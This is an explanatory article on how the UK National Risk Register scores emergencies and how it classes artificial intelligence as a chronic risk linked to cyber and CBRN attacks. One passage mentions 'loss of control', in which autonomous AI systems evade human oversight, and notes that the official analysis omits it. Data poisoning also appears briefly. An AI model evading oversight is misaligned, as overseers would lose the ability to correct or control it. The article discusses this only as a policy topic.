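# The UK National Risk Register and its treatment of artificial intelligence

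## What the register is and how it scores a risk

The National Risk Register is the UK government's public list of the most serious emergencies that could strike the country, from floods and power cuts to terrorist attacks and pandemics. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government departments, has published it since 2008 and released the current edition on 14 July 2026. For each emergency, officials describe one bad but plausible scenario and give it separate scores for likelihood and harm. Artificial intelligence has no score of its own. The government treats it as a long-term problem to assess separately, but acknowledges that it can make some of the scored emergencies, such as cyber attacks, easier to cause. Whether this approach to AI is sensible depends largely on what the scores measure.

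### The public register and the classified assessment

The register is based on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document in which the government assesses the most serious risks to the UK and its interests overseas. The Cabinet Office calls the register the "external version" of the NSRA on the publication page of the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). It writes the register for people who plan for emergencies as part of their work, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations, and directs households to a separate website, Prepare.

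Departments and local resilience forums use the NSRA to build their emergency plans. The forums are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies. England has 38 and Wales has four, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. Each forum writes a Community Risk Register for its own area, and local priorities differ widely. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists fuel deliveries to rural communities among Cumbria's priorities, and the food supply and the financial system among London's.

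For its first fifteen years, the register did not follow the structure and content of the classified NSRA. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), published on 3 August 2023, three years after the previous edition, adopted the NSRA's structure and method. The Cabinet Office declassified more information than ever before and withheld only what it judged too sensitive for security or commercial reasons. It also removed long-term "chronic" risks because the NSRA had dropped them. Outsiders can check the alignment for at least one entry because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) disclosed the pandemic page of an official-sensitive government risk assessment. The scenario on that page matches the one in the 2023 register almost word for word.

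The UK Government published the next edition, the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), on 16 January 2025. It was the first to draw on a "dynamic" NSRA, in which departments reassess risks on a rolling basis. Previously, officials produced the whole assessment every two years.

In 2023 the register held 89 risks in nine themes:

- terrorism
- cyber
- state threats
- geographic and diplomatic risks
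- accidents and systems failures
- natural and environmental hazards
- human, animal and plant health
- societal risks
- conflict and instability

The total was still 89 in 2025, according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 in all. The linked scenarios appear to be extra variants of a single risk, such as tidal, river and surface-water flooding.

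Officials choose a representative set of risks rather than listing every possible one, then plan for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of an essential service. Existing plans may therefore cover an emergency that isn't on the list if its effects resemble those of a listed risk.

### From scenario to score

Every risk has an owner, a department or public body that assesses it and is accountable for the assessment. For instance, the Department of Health and Social Care owns the pandemic risk. The owner first agrees with experts on a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after highly unlikely variants are excluded. The scenario is not a forecast, and the Cabinet Office defends it as a basis for proportionate planning.

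The choice of scenario is important because both scores apply to that scenario, not to the type of event in general. A variant that the owner sets aside as too improbable receives no score, however much damage it would do.

The owner next estimates the likelihood that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed window, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. The government uses the shorter window because malicious threats change faster. For non-malicious risks, the estimate is based on data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, assessors weigh the intent of hostile actors to carry it out, their capability to do so, and the vulnerability of the likely targets. They combine these into a single percentage, though the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* contains no formula for doing so. The percentage is then converted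 to a score from 1 to 5.

Impact also runs from 1 to 5, and it covers seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which includes deaths, injuries and evacuations
- behaviour, including public outrage
- essential services
- the economy
- the environment
- security
- international relations and order

Assessors rate the scenario from 0 to 5 on each dimension, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and combine the ratings into one overall score. They look mainly at harm within the UK, even when the event itself happens abroad. The government published sample thresholds in 2023:

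| Score | Chance of the scenario within the window | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The current edition seems to use the same thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* quotes a 2026 entry rated "moderate", a score of 3, with up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

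Both scales are logarithmic. The upper limit of each likelihood band is about five times that of the band below, and the same is true of the bands for deaths. This makes it possible to plot local accidents and national catastrophes on one chart, but the chart takes some care to read. A likelihood of 5–25% counts as "highly unlikely" on the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use for probabilities, and the Cabinet Office prints that label beside the score. The 2026 guide labels the same band "High", since few risks on the list fall in a higher band. Both labels are defensible, but a reader who sees only one could easily be misled.

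Because the two windows differ in length, risks with the same likelihood score can differ more than twofold in expected frequency. If the danger is constant from year to year, a score of 4 means a yearly chance of roughly 1–6% for a natural hazard but 2.5–13% for an attack.

Panels of outside and government experts then challenge the owner's draft. They look for gaps in the evidence and inconsistent impact scores, and the government hopes they will also guard against groupthink. Each score has a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that might change the result. On each risk's page, lines extending from the plotted dot show this uncertainty.

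The Cabinet Office plots the risks on a matrix of impact against likelihood. Some of the most sensitive risks appear only in groups, each plotted at the average of its members' scores. For example, the 2023 matrix has one dot for terrorist attacks on transport, although the register has separate entries for maritime, rail and aviation incidents. Readers can't tell from the average how bad the worst risk in a group is.

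### The pandemic entry

In their guide to the 2026 edition, for example, officials give a future pandemic an impact score of 5, "catastrophic", and a likelihood score of 4, which means a 5–25% chance within five years. They assume that up to half the population develops symptoms. Only one other risk, a failure of water infrastructure, has the same position on the matrix.

A 5–25% chance over five years, spread evenly, is about 1–6% a year and 19–68% over twenty years. An organisation planning that far ahead should therefore treat the scenario as a serious possibility, despite its "highly unlikely" label.

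In this scenario, half of the UK's population of about 69 million would fall ill, or some 34 to 35 million people. In the Cabinet Office's 2023 scenario, 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care and 2.5% would die, in an emergency lasting at least nine months. If those ratios still hold, this scenario implies around 1.4 million hospital patients and 860,000 deaths.

The top band for deaths begins just above 1,000, so an accident that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed 860,000 would both score 5. If the fivefold steps continued, the pandemic would score 9. The scale separates smaller disasters quite finely but does not separate the largest ones, where the differences in deaths are greatest.

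Planners can still use the entry to check how prepared they are. A company can test whether it would keep running with much of its staff ill, and a hospital can compare its surge capacity with the number of patients in the entry. Central government did something similar on a larger scale in 2026, when it assessed 23 national response capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios (Cabinet Office, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2026).

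But the planner cannot tell the overall chance of a pandemic from the 5–25% figure, because it covers only one severe scenario, and milder outbreaks may well be more likely. The UK Health Security Agency, the national public health body, puts the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a new coronavirus above 25% over five years, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. The two estimates appear to conflict, but the agency may have had a different scenario in mind.

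The 2023 pandemic scenario is explicitly "unmitigated", meaning that it describes the harm before any countermeasures take effect, so the score also doesn't measure how well the country would cope. The scenario assumes that half the population falls ill, but the government acknowledges in the guide that the real share could be higher or lower, depending on the pathogen.

### Criticism of the method, and the government's replies

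The method did badly when Covid-19 struck, before any of these revisions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also disclosed an entry for pandemic influenza from an earlier National Risk Assessment. Officials reasoned that a plan for influenza would largely work for other airborne illnesses. They foresaw the possibility of a coronavirus but badly underestimated it. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired a Lords inquiry into risk planning, told the House of Lords (2023) that the official forecast for a coronavirus pandemic had been up to 100 deaths. By the time he spoke, some 211,000 people had died. He also recalled a senior official's assurance that other governments regarded the NSRA as a "gold standard".

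The Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, published in 2024, criticised the reliance on single scenarios. With only one worst case per risk, planners may prepare just for that case, and the next emergency may differ from it in an important way, as Covid-19 differed from influenza. The Royal Academy of Engineering had reached a similar view earlier, after the Cabinet Office commissioned it in January 2021 to review the method of the 2019 NSRA. Its report, *Building resilience*, sets out lessons from 17 case studies in industry and government. One of the report's seven principles is to consider a range of scenarios for each risk, which helps planners identify the different capabilities they might need.

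The single scenario is useful because it gives every department the same kind of thing to score, and without that the matrix would be hard to compile or read. The government still uses it. Officials first rewrote the pandemic scenario in more general terms, and it now allows for all five routes of transmission. This fixes the entry that failed but leaves the method unchanged, because a more broadly worded scenario still produces one set of numbers.

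The government went somewhat further in its replies to the Inquiry. In a July 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) promised a review of the NSRA method that would examine how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. It also reported new expert panels to challenge assumptions, and a pilot with the Academy of an approach in which officials would consider a broader range of scenarios alongside the country's capacity to respond to them. A year later the review was still under way, and the Cabinet Office expected to apply its lessons from 2027. The 2026 edition therefore used the method the Inquiry had criticised.

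The Academy also wanted impact and preparedness to drive decisions, with "less focus on likelihood". This argument is strongest for events that are rare or have never happened, because their likelihood percentages rest more on judgement than on records, yet still decide their column on the matrix. But a government with a limited budget needs to rank a long list of serious risks, and without likelihood it would have to spend as much on unlikely dangers as on likely ones. Likelihood remains one of the matrix's two axes, although the Academy says that many of its specific recommendations entered the next NSRA.

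In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), Lord Arbuthnot's committee found the whole system of risk management deficient and too inflexible. According to PreventionWeb's summary, also titled *Preparing for extreme risks*, the committee asked the government to build general preparedness instead of trying to forecast and mitigate risks one by one. The committee also wanted to end what it called a "culture of secrecy" around the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA).

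The UK Government accepted the "spirit" of this in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). It then did much to reduce secrecy, publishing far more of the classified assessment in the 2023 register than in any earlier edition. It made less progress on the larger demand. The government does plan for common consequences, which is a form of general preparedness, but the register is still a list of discrete risks, each with its own pair of scores.

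A second Lords committee returned to that point on 16 November 2026. In *Are we ready?* (House of Lords, 2026), it called current resilience plans largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time, when several might happen together or trigger one another. The government had already made some provision for this. Its 2026 guide advises organisations to consider how their plans would work if, for example, power and water failed at once, and the Cabinet Office is developing a digital version of the NSRA in which officials can trace the connections between risks. The public matrix, however, has no way to plot a combined emergency.

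## Why AI is classed as a chronic risk

The matrix also has no place for a danger that builds up steadily and never becomes a single emergency. Since 2023 the UK Government has called such dangers "chronic" risks and reserved the scored entries for "acute" ones. An acute risk is a discrete event that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. In a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials say these challenges "build incrementally".

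Under the 2023 definition, chronic risks usually, but "not always", take longer to develop than acute ones. The two kinds differ more clearly in how the government responds. It prepares emergency plans for acute risks and changes policy, strategy or day-to-day operations for chronic ones. The definition does not depend on the amount of harm.

Officials said they separated chronic risks from acute ones because emergency planners use the register, and it is easier for them to use if it lists only risks they might have to respond to. A local resilience forum, for example, can rehearse evacuating a flooded town but can do very little about the warming that makes floods more frequent. Officials also thought chronic risks needed their own assessment process, which they were still setting up in August 2023.

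### Where the line falls for older risks

Climate change fits the chronic category well. The UK has warmed by 1.2°C since the pre-industrial period, with no clear date on which the warming became an emergency. The sudden effects of climate change, such as floods, heatwaves, droughts and wildfires, have their own scored entries, so planners lose little by not having one for the underlying trend.

Climate tipping points, at which part of the climate system shifts abruptly, are awkward to classify. An MP asked the Cabinet Office how it had considered them when it updated the register in January 2025. Jarvis (2025), the minister who replied in *Climate Change*, said that the register focuses on emergencies over the next two to five years, and that officials consider longer-term trends because these could change the likelihood or impact of the listed risks.

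Antimicrobial resistance, the process by which bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them, has moved between being scored and unscored. The government discussed it without a score in 2017. In 2020 it plotted the risk on the matrix, but also described it in a section on long-term trends, whose likelihood and impact officials said they did not assess. In 2023 the government removed it from the matrix and classed it as a chronic risk. Serious and organised crime entered the register in 2020, with three positions on the matrix, and left the scored list in the next edition.

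Neither antimicrobial resistance nor organised crime had become less serious. In 2023 the government estimated that antimicrobial resistance caused 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and that organised crime cost at least £37 billion a year. Both figures fall in the top impact band, so a chronic risk can be as harmful as any risk on the matrix.

There is still a good argument for taking chronic risks off the register. Drug-resistant infections already kill people every week, so a likelihood score would be of little use unless the assessor chose a higher level of harm as the threshold. It is more useful to know how fast the problem is growing and what would slow it.

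### AI in the 2023 edition

In 2023, the government acknowledged that AI is harder to classify than climate change and antimicrobial resistance, which it gave as examples of chronic risks. Officials described AI as another risk they were examining, with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". They said it could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, and could make the economy less competitive if the country handled it improperly.

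The passage treats AI as both an acute and a chronic risk, but its two examples are gradual, so they fit most naturally under chronic risks. Harm to competitiveness is an unusual danger to list, because it seems to include the possibility that Britain gains too little from AI.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, pointed out in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that AI was missing from the acute risks, even though officials had said it spanned both acute and chronic risks. It suggested that AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. The government also uses disinformation as an example, and it can reasonably be either kind of risk, since a false rumour that starts a riot needs a response that night but a slow loss of trust in the news does not.

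The 2023 edition also has a short section headed "Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and their capabilities". It begins with the benefits, such as faster progress in pharmaceuticals, and mentions "a range of potential risks" without listing them. The rest is mostly about what the government was doing:

- the Foundation Models Taskforce, a government team that officials mention here for its work to speed up the benefits of AI
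- a promise to host the first global summit on AI safety, where countries, companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the risks
- the National AI Strategy of 2021, on the move to an economy that uses AI widely
- a commitment, from a 2023 white paper, to set up a central function to identify and monitor AI risks

These are policies and institutions, which the government says it uses to deal with chronic risks. The section has no reasonable worst-case scenario or score, and none of the 63 numbered risks on the 2023 matrix is about AI.

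### How the press read it

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from these few paragraphs. OODA Loop, a technology and security site, summarised another outlet's story that the UK had officially classed AI as a security threat for the first time. Tech Monitor (2023) and Hackread's *AI Flagged as “Chronic Risk” in UK Government’s Risk Register 2023 Report* both reported that AI appeared in the register for the first time. But Owen (2023) reported in Civil Service World's *Climate change dropped from government risk register* that the government had "dropped" AI, along with climate change, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance.

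The 2020 National Risk Register largely explains why AI is classed as a chronic risk. In its section on long-term trends, the UK Government named AI and quantum technologies as developments that would change how the economy functions and how people work. It wrote that much of the change might be beneficial, but that people should stay aware of it and work through the implications. AI had no score in that edition either.

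| Risk | 2020 edition | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | long-term trend, no score | chronic, with its own section | chronic, listed |
| Antimicrobial resistance | scored, and also a long-term trend | chronic, with its own section | chronic, listed |
| Serious and organised crime | scored, in three parts | chronic, with its own section | chronic, listed |
| Artificial intelligence | named within a trend, no score | chronic, with its own section | chronic, listed |

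AI had appeared in the register before 2023, and the government introduced the four sections as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR". The government had not dropped AI, which had never been on the matrix and now had more space than before. Owen's word is accurate for organised crime and antimicrobial resistance, which did lose their scores.

OODA Loop's version is closer to the text, because the "chronic" label was new and AI was among the first risks to receive it. But "security threat" is too strong for a passage whose examples are misinformation and weaker competitiveness. Tech Monitor quoted the Labour MP Darren Jones, who complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to deal with it. His description was fair, because AI had one short section and a few sentences in a document of about 190 pages.

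### The 2025 edition

The next edition, published in January 2025, contained even less information about AI. The UK Government reprinted the 2023 sentences on AI almost unchanged, including the statement that AI was a risk "being examined", but replaced the separate section with a table of 26 chronic risks. "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" was one of the five risks listed under technology and cybersecurity.

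The table came from the new process that officials had promised in 2023. The assessment behind it was still classified, so for another six months the public knew that AI was listed but not how the government had assessed it. Ministers have since treated the listing as settling the matter. In a written answer of February 2026, excerpted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government told an MP that the 2025 register refers to the challenges of AI "as a chronic risk". The 2025 register also contains the "spanning" sentence, but the excerpt does not repeat it.

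### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government released a public version of its *Chronic risks analysis* on 8 July 2025, almost two years after taking chronic risks off the matrix. Officials call it the first government assessment designed for medium- and long-term risks on its publication page. The Cabinet Office produced it with the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. It covers 26 risks in seven themes, though officials withheld the entry on end-to-end encryption because they were still reviewing it.

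None of the risks has a probability. In the method chapter of the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, officials explain that chronic risks are systemic and long-lasting, which makes the usual assessments based on probability "less effective". They worked in three steps instead:

1. **Evidence gathering.** Officials reviewed the literature on each risk, and experts from across government and universities challenged their drafts. Most of this went into the account of how things stand now.
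2. **Futures work.** They took ideas about how each risk might develop from existing government scenarios, and held workshops where no such scenarios existed.
3. **Impact mapping.** They identified which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another, and used the links to build difficult situations in which policymakers could test their plans.

Officials encourage organisations to run a similar exercise. In their example, a company considers how three chronic risks could combine, namely cyber threats, AI and skills shortages. Criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attacks become more frequent and more severe, and many firms can't find the extra cyber security staff they need. The company's staff then work out the consequences over periods from one year to twenty years or more, and choose what to change now.

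This may well be more useful to a manager than a percentage, because it shows how one problem makes another worse, which the matrix cannot do. But nobody can rank the results. The analysis gives AI and skills shortages about the same amount of space, and a minister with money for only one of them would have no score to guide the choice.

The case against assigning probabilities is also stronger for some effects of AI than for others. It makes little sense to estimate the chance that AI will affect the labour market within five years, because businesses are already using it and the effect is a matter of degree. But a terrorist attack with a weapon that AI helped to design would be a discrete event, and the government routinely estimates the likelihood of attacks. The AI entry includes that danger as a link to a scored risk.

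### The AI entry

The four-page entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its opening definition lists three lasting problems: progress that outpaces safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy.

The account of current evidence covers a wide range of issues. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, and attackers can "poison" the data to distort a model's output. Criminals can use AI for fraud and to produce child sexual abuse material. A few large companies hold much of the AI market. If automation puts people out of work, the government may collect less income tax. Heavier use of AI could widen global inequality and raise energy consumption.

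Officials identify three vulnerabilities. Bias may hurt groups that are already vulnerable, repetitive jobs in fields such as finance and insurance are easy to automate, and AI may enable people who previously lacked the skill to carry out cyber attacks. Their examples of mitigation are the NHS AI Lab, a new Laboratory for AI Security Research, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and advises governments.

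In the section on the future, officials expect that AI-generated disinformation could increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies in the short term, particularly among people who have lost their jobs. Easier access to AI, especially to open-source models, could also help less sophisticated attackers. The longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will displace or create, and whether an arms race between countries will make it harder to agree on limits to misuse. The section gives no dates for the short or longer term, although the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked in 2023 for chronic risks to be assessed over 15 to 25 years, with extreme risks included.

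Officials do not discuss loss of control in the entry, an extreme risk in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. They come closest with the phrase about progress outpacing safety measures. In the harms they describe, people misuse AI, train it on bad data, or replace workers with it. None of these harms involves an AI system acting against the wishes of the people running it.

The government had already covered loss of control in its October 2023 report on frontier AI, according to CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*, and it includes such scenarios in an internal AI risk register. Officials may have found the subject too speculative for a public document. They warn against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" in their advice on workshops, but also recommend brainstorming sessions in which participants reject nothing as too improbable.

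Parts of the entry were out of date when it appeared, and others have aged since. Officials state that the computing power used to train AI models is "currently" doubling every three to four months, but their source is a government review from 2023. At that rate, computing power would grow 64 to 256 times over two years, so officials needed to check the rate again before calling it current in 2025. The examples of what AI can do, such as passing exams and making images from text, also come from a 2023 paper and poorly represent the systems of late 2026.

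The cautious language about cyber attacks is also out of date. In July 2025 officials wrote that progress in AI "may" raise the risk and enable new attackers. Nine months later, ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre warned business leaders in an open letter that a new generation of models was becoming able to find weaknesses in software, a task that previously needed rare expertise, according to IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026). Officials described their analysis as a snapshot, but they promised a new one only before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029.

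The UK Government still classes AI as a chronic risk. Its guide to the July 2026 edition lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The guide defines chronic risks more narrowly than the 2023 definition did, as risks that do their damage gradually, "over many years", and it drops the words "not always". AI fits this definition less well than the old one, given how much the official warnings about cyber attacks changed in nine months. The government now relies on the owners of the scored risks to account for such changes by showing how AI and other chronic risks could affect the emergencies they assess.

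## How AI enters the scored risks

A chronic risk can do harm on its own and also make an emergency more likely or worse. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* gives the examples of climate change, which makes severe weather more frequent and more damaging, and antimicrobial resistance, which worsens outbreaks of infectious disease. AI could work the same way. If it helps criminals break into computer networks, the effect should appear in the score for cyber attacks, and the register would account for AI without an entry for it.

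This works only if the risk owners check for the effect, which the UK Government requires in its guide to the 2026 edition. At every update they "must also evidence" how chronic risks show up in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. Officials name AI as an example of a chronic risk, along with climate change and reliance on global supply chains. The wording is firmer than the government's line on emergencies that happen at the same time. In March, Jarvis (2026) told an MP in *National Security* that policy makers are "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks.

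The guide doesn't explain how far evidence about AI should change a risk's score, and officials don't require risk owners to publish that evidence, so outsiders have to look for AI in the register's entries.

### Links to cyber and CBRN attacks

The AI entry of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* links AI to cyber attacks and to attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The 2026 guide repeats that AI lets less skilled people carry out cyber attacks, and adds that it can automate the launch of attacks, making them faster and more efficient.

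AI is linked to the CBRN risks because it could help someone design a weapon. The 2026 register has three CBRN entries. On the guide's matrix, they appear to range from an attack of limited impact, with a 5–25% chance within two years, to a catastrophic one with a chance below 5%. AI might not affect them equally, because an attacker with expert advice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a mass-casualty weapon.

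Claims about AI and CBRN weapons are also harder to test than claims about AI and hacking. Cyber attacks happen constantly, so officials can check whether attackers are using AI and whether it helps them. CBRN attacks are so rare that assessors must rely mostly on expert judgement. The guide's only example of AI's effect on a listed risk is cyber attacks, so the public can't tell whether the owners of the CBRN entries have changed anything because of AI.

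### The 2026 additions

The Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, although it and the guide name eight between them. Six of the eight concern digital systems or democracy. The other two, disruption of the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas transmission network, have no obvious connection with AI.

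| New entry | Likelihood | Impact | Where officials connect it with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | 5–25% in two years | 3 | guide and press release |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | 5–25% in two years | 3 | press release |
| Cyber attack on police systems | 5–25% in two years | 3 | press release |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | 5–25% in five years | 4 | guide |
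| Digital resilience failure | 5–25% in five years | 4 | guide |
| Interference in the democratic process | not given in the guide | not given in the guide | neither |

The scores for the three cyber attacks and most of the scenario descriptions come from Infosecurity Magazine. The scores for the next two entries are based on where they appear to sit on the guide's matrix. In the attack on data infrastructure, a "disruptive and sophisticated" attacker hits one or more colocation data centres, where many organisations rent space for their servers, and steals customer information, intellectual property or operational details. Disaster recovery takes days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. An attack on police systems could compromise investigations and prosecutions, endanger staff and cut officers off from intelligence. The worst effects would last several days, and some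 disruption could last months.

Digital resilience failure can happen without an attacker. Officials based the scenario on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. In the scenario, communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting shut down, and smartphones and other smart devices fail widely. Infosecurity Magazine gives a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. These ranges probably come from the lines that show uncertainty around the risk's plotted dot. Officials list disruption of data infrastructure as a separate accident or systems failure.

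The entry on democratic interference covers attacks on election infrastructure, a worsening online information space, harassment of candidates or voters, and the hacking and leaking of sensitive information. It also covers foreign involvement in any of these.

AI plays no part in these scenarios as the magazine describes them. In the guide, however, officials put digital resilience failure and the two data infrastructure entries under the heading "technology and AI" because, they say, advances in technology, including AI, have left the country reliant on systems with weaknesses. They explain the water entry by citing reported cyber attacks on the water sector. The government presents the three cyber attacks against the background of "a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence" only in the press release.

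The entry on democratic interference may be where AI most clearly belongs, because AI makes convincing fake recordings cheap to produce. The government had predicted in 2025 that AI-generated disinformation could increase mistrust of public institutions, but it does not connect this entry with AI in either document.

### How AI could change the water score

In the water scenario, an attacker plants destructive malware in a water company's operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and valves. The company can no longer monitor or control its systems. A large population loses water and wastewater services, some people are hurt or killed, and recovery could take several months.

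AI probably affects intent least of the three factors behind the likelihood of an attack (intent, capability and vulnerability). A hostile government may want to disrupt British water supplies with or without AI. But if AI makes attacks easier, it might tempt criminals who once thought a water company was too much trouble.

AI affects capability more directly. An attacker has to find a weakness, write code to exploit it, and learn enough about unfamiliar control equipment to do damage. AI can shorten each step, and a group that could previously manage only the first might now manage all of them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques, according to *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026). It does not expect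 them to hand most attacks entirely to autonomous systems.

AI could raise or lower vulnerability. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications or remote services, sending phishing messages, or misusing valid accounts (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Defenders can use AI to find such weaknesses too. In Project DROMOS, a government trial, AI systems found "hundreds of potential security issues" in live government environments (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a flaw remains open until someone installs the fix, and a water company can't easily switch off a treatment works to update its computers. The company becomes more vulnerable if attackers find flaws faster than it can repair them.

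Assessors then reduce all this to one percentage and one score. Suppose they had put the chance of the water attack at 6% over two years, and AI then tripled the rate at which such attacks succeed. The chance would rise to about 17%, but the likelihood score would stay at 4. If they had started from 10%, the same tripling would raise the chance to about 27% and the score to 5. The government publishes the band but not the starting figure, so a reader can't tell how close the score is to changing.

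AI could also have large effects that leave a score unchanged, if it helps attackers and defenders about equally. The water entry is new, so it has no earlier score for comparison.

The score may not be specific to water, either. All three new cyber attacks have the same pair of scores, and in the guide officials use a single number, 11, for cyber attacks, which appears to be at the same position on the matrix. The Record noted that the 2023 edition aggregated all cyber attacks, even though one of them, a total failure of the electricity transmission network, could be catastrophic. If officials still do this, a change in the danger to water companies would barely change the average. The harm figures may not be specific to each attack either. Infosecurity Magazine lists up to 200 deaths for the attack on data centres, but 200 is the top of the band for a score of 3 and may not be anyone's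 estimate for that scenario.

Risk owners could add a sentence to each entry on whether AI had raised or lowered the likelihood since the last edition, and through which of the three factors. This would show AI's contribution without revealing anything sensitive.

### The warning of November 2026

Less than four months after the register appeared, the NCSC was much more explicit about AI. In its annual review, published on 3 November 2026, the agency called it "highly likely" that the country's critical infrastructure would suffer a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware by 2028. The headline of its *Cyber chief* (2026) summarised this as attacks "within two years", which is nearly the same period as the register's window for attacks.

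The two assessments give very different likelihoods, but for different events. On the intelligence analysts' yardstick, the NCSC's "highly likely" means about 80–90%, whereas the register gives its new cyber entries a likelihood of 5–25%. Ransomware that locked a water company's billing system for a day would fulfil the NCSC's prediction, while the register's scenario requires a large population to lose its water supply. Constantin reports that the NCSC counted 80 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2026, so serious attacks are already common, but the register's scenarios are much worse than most of them.

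The prediction could also come true without any increase in risk, if criminals who would have attacked anyway simply adopt better malware. Their attacks would then be "AI-powered" even if the number of victims stayed the same. A separate warning from Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, bears more directly on the likelihood score. He saw a "real prospect" that cyber incidents would increase within months to a level never seen before. In a speech quoted in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), he attributed this to attackers' new ability to discover and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable.

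Horne added that this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Darren Jones had said almost the opposite when he announced the new register in July, claiming that AI "offers new ways for criminals to carry out cyber-attacks". Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, had complained as a backbencher that the 2023 edition barely mentioned AI. If AI mainly multiplies familiar attacks, the register's risk owners can keep their scenarios and revise the likelihoods, but if it makes new kinds of attack possible, they also need new scenarios.

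Horne's account has more evidence behind it, since most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, stolen passwords and human error. Even so, larger attacks could cause emergencies that the existing scenarios don't cover. The water entry, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, concerns one company. If an attacker used AI to hit several at once, neighbouring companies could not lend each other tankers and engineers.

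There are reasons not to raise the scores too quickly. Martin reports that when the review appeared, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that software companies were finding and fixing. The NCSC also believes that, given investment and clear direction, the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. The government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of defensive AI agents, though neither sum will do much for a water company that doesn't install available fixes.

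Departments can quickly add such news to the rolling classified assessment, but the public register changes only when the government publishes a new edition, and the last two came 18 months apart. With a gap that long, three quarters of the two-year period that a cyber attack score covers would have passed before readers saw a revised score.

### Dependence on foreign technology

Four MPs asked for a different kind of digital risk to enter the register in April 2026. Siân Berry of the Greens, Clive Lewis of Labour, Victoria Collins of the Liberal Democrats and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru wrote to two committee chairs and to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the minister responsible for the register, as Berry (2026), in *Calling for changes to the national risk register*, records. In the letter, Berry, Collins and colleagues (2026) made three requests:

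- explicit acute risks in the register for state interference in the UK's digital systems
- a national debate on the country's digital dependence
- publication of the government's analysis of chronic technology risks, including those from AI

The first request stems from a concern that a foreign government could use its own laws against the UK through the UK's suppliers. Open Rights Group's *MPs call for publication of secret documents that outline chronic risks* gives the example of a dispute with the United States over Iran or Greenland, in which the US government could compel technology companies to cut off services or carry out surveillance.

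The government had already met much of the third request. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published nine months before the letter, has entries on AI, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. End-to-end encryption was the only one of the MPs' four topics missing from it. The MPs may have wanted the fuller internal analysis.

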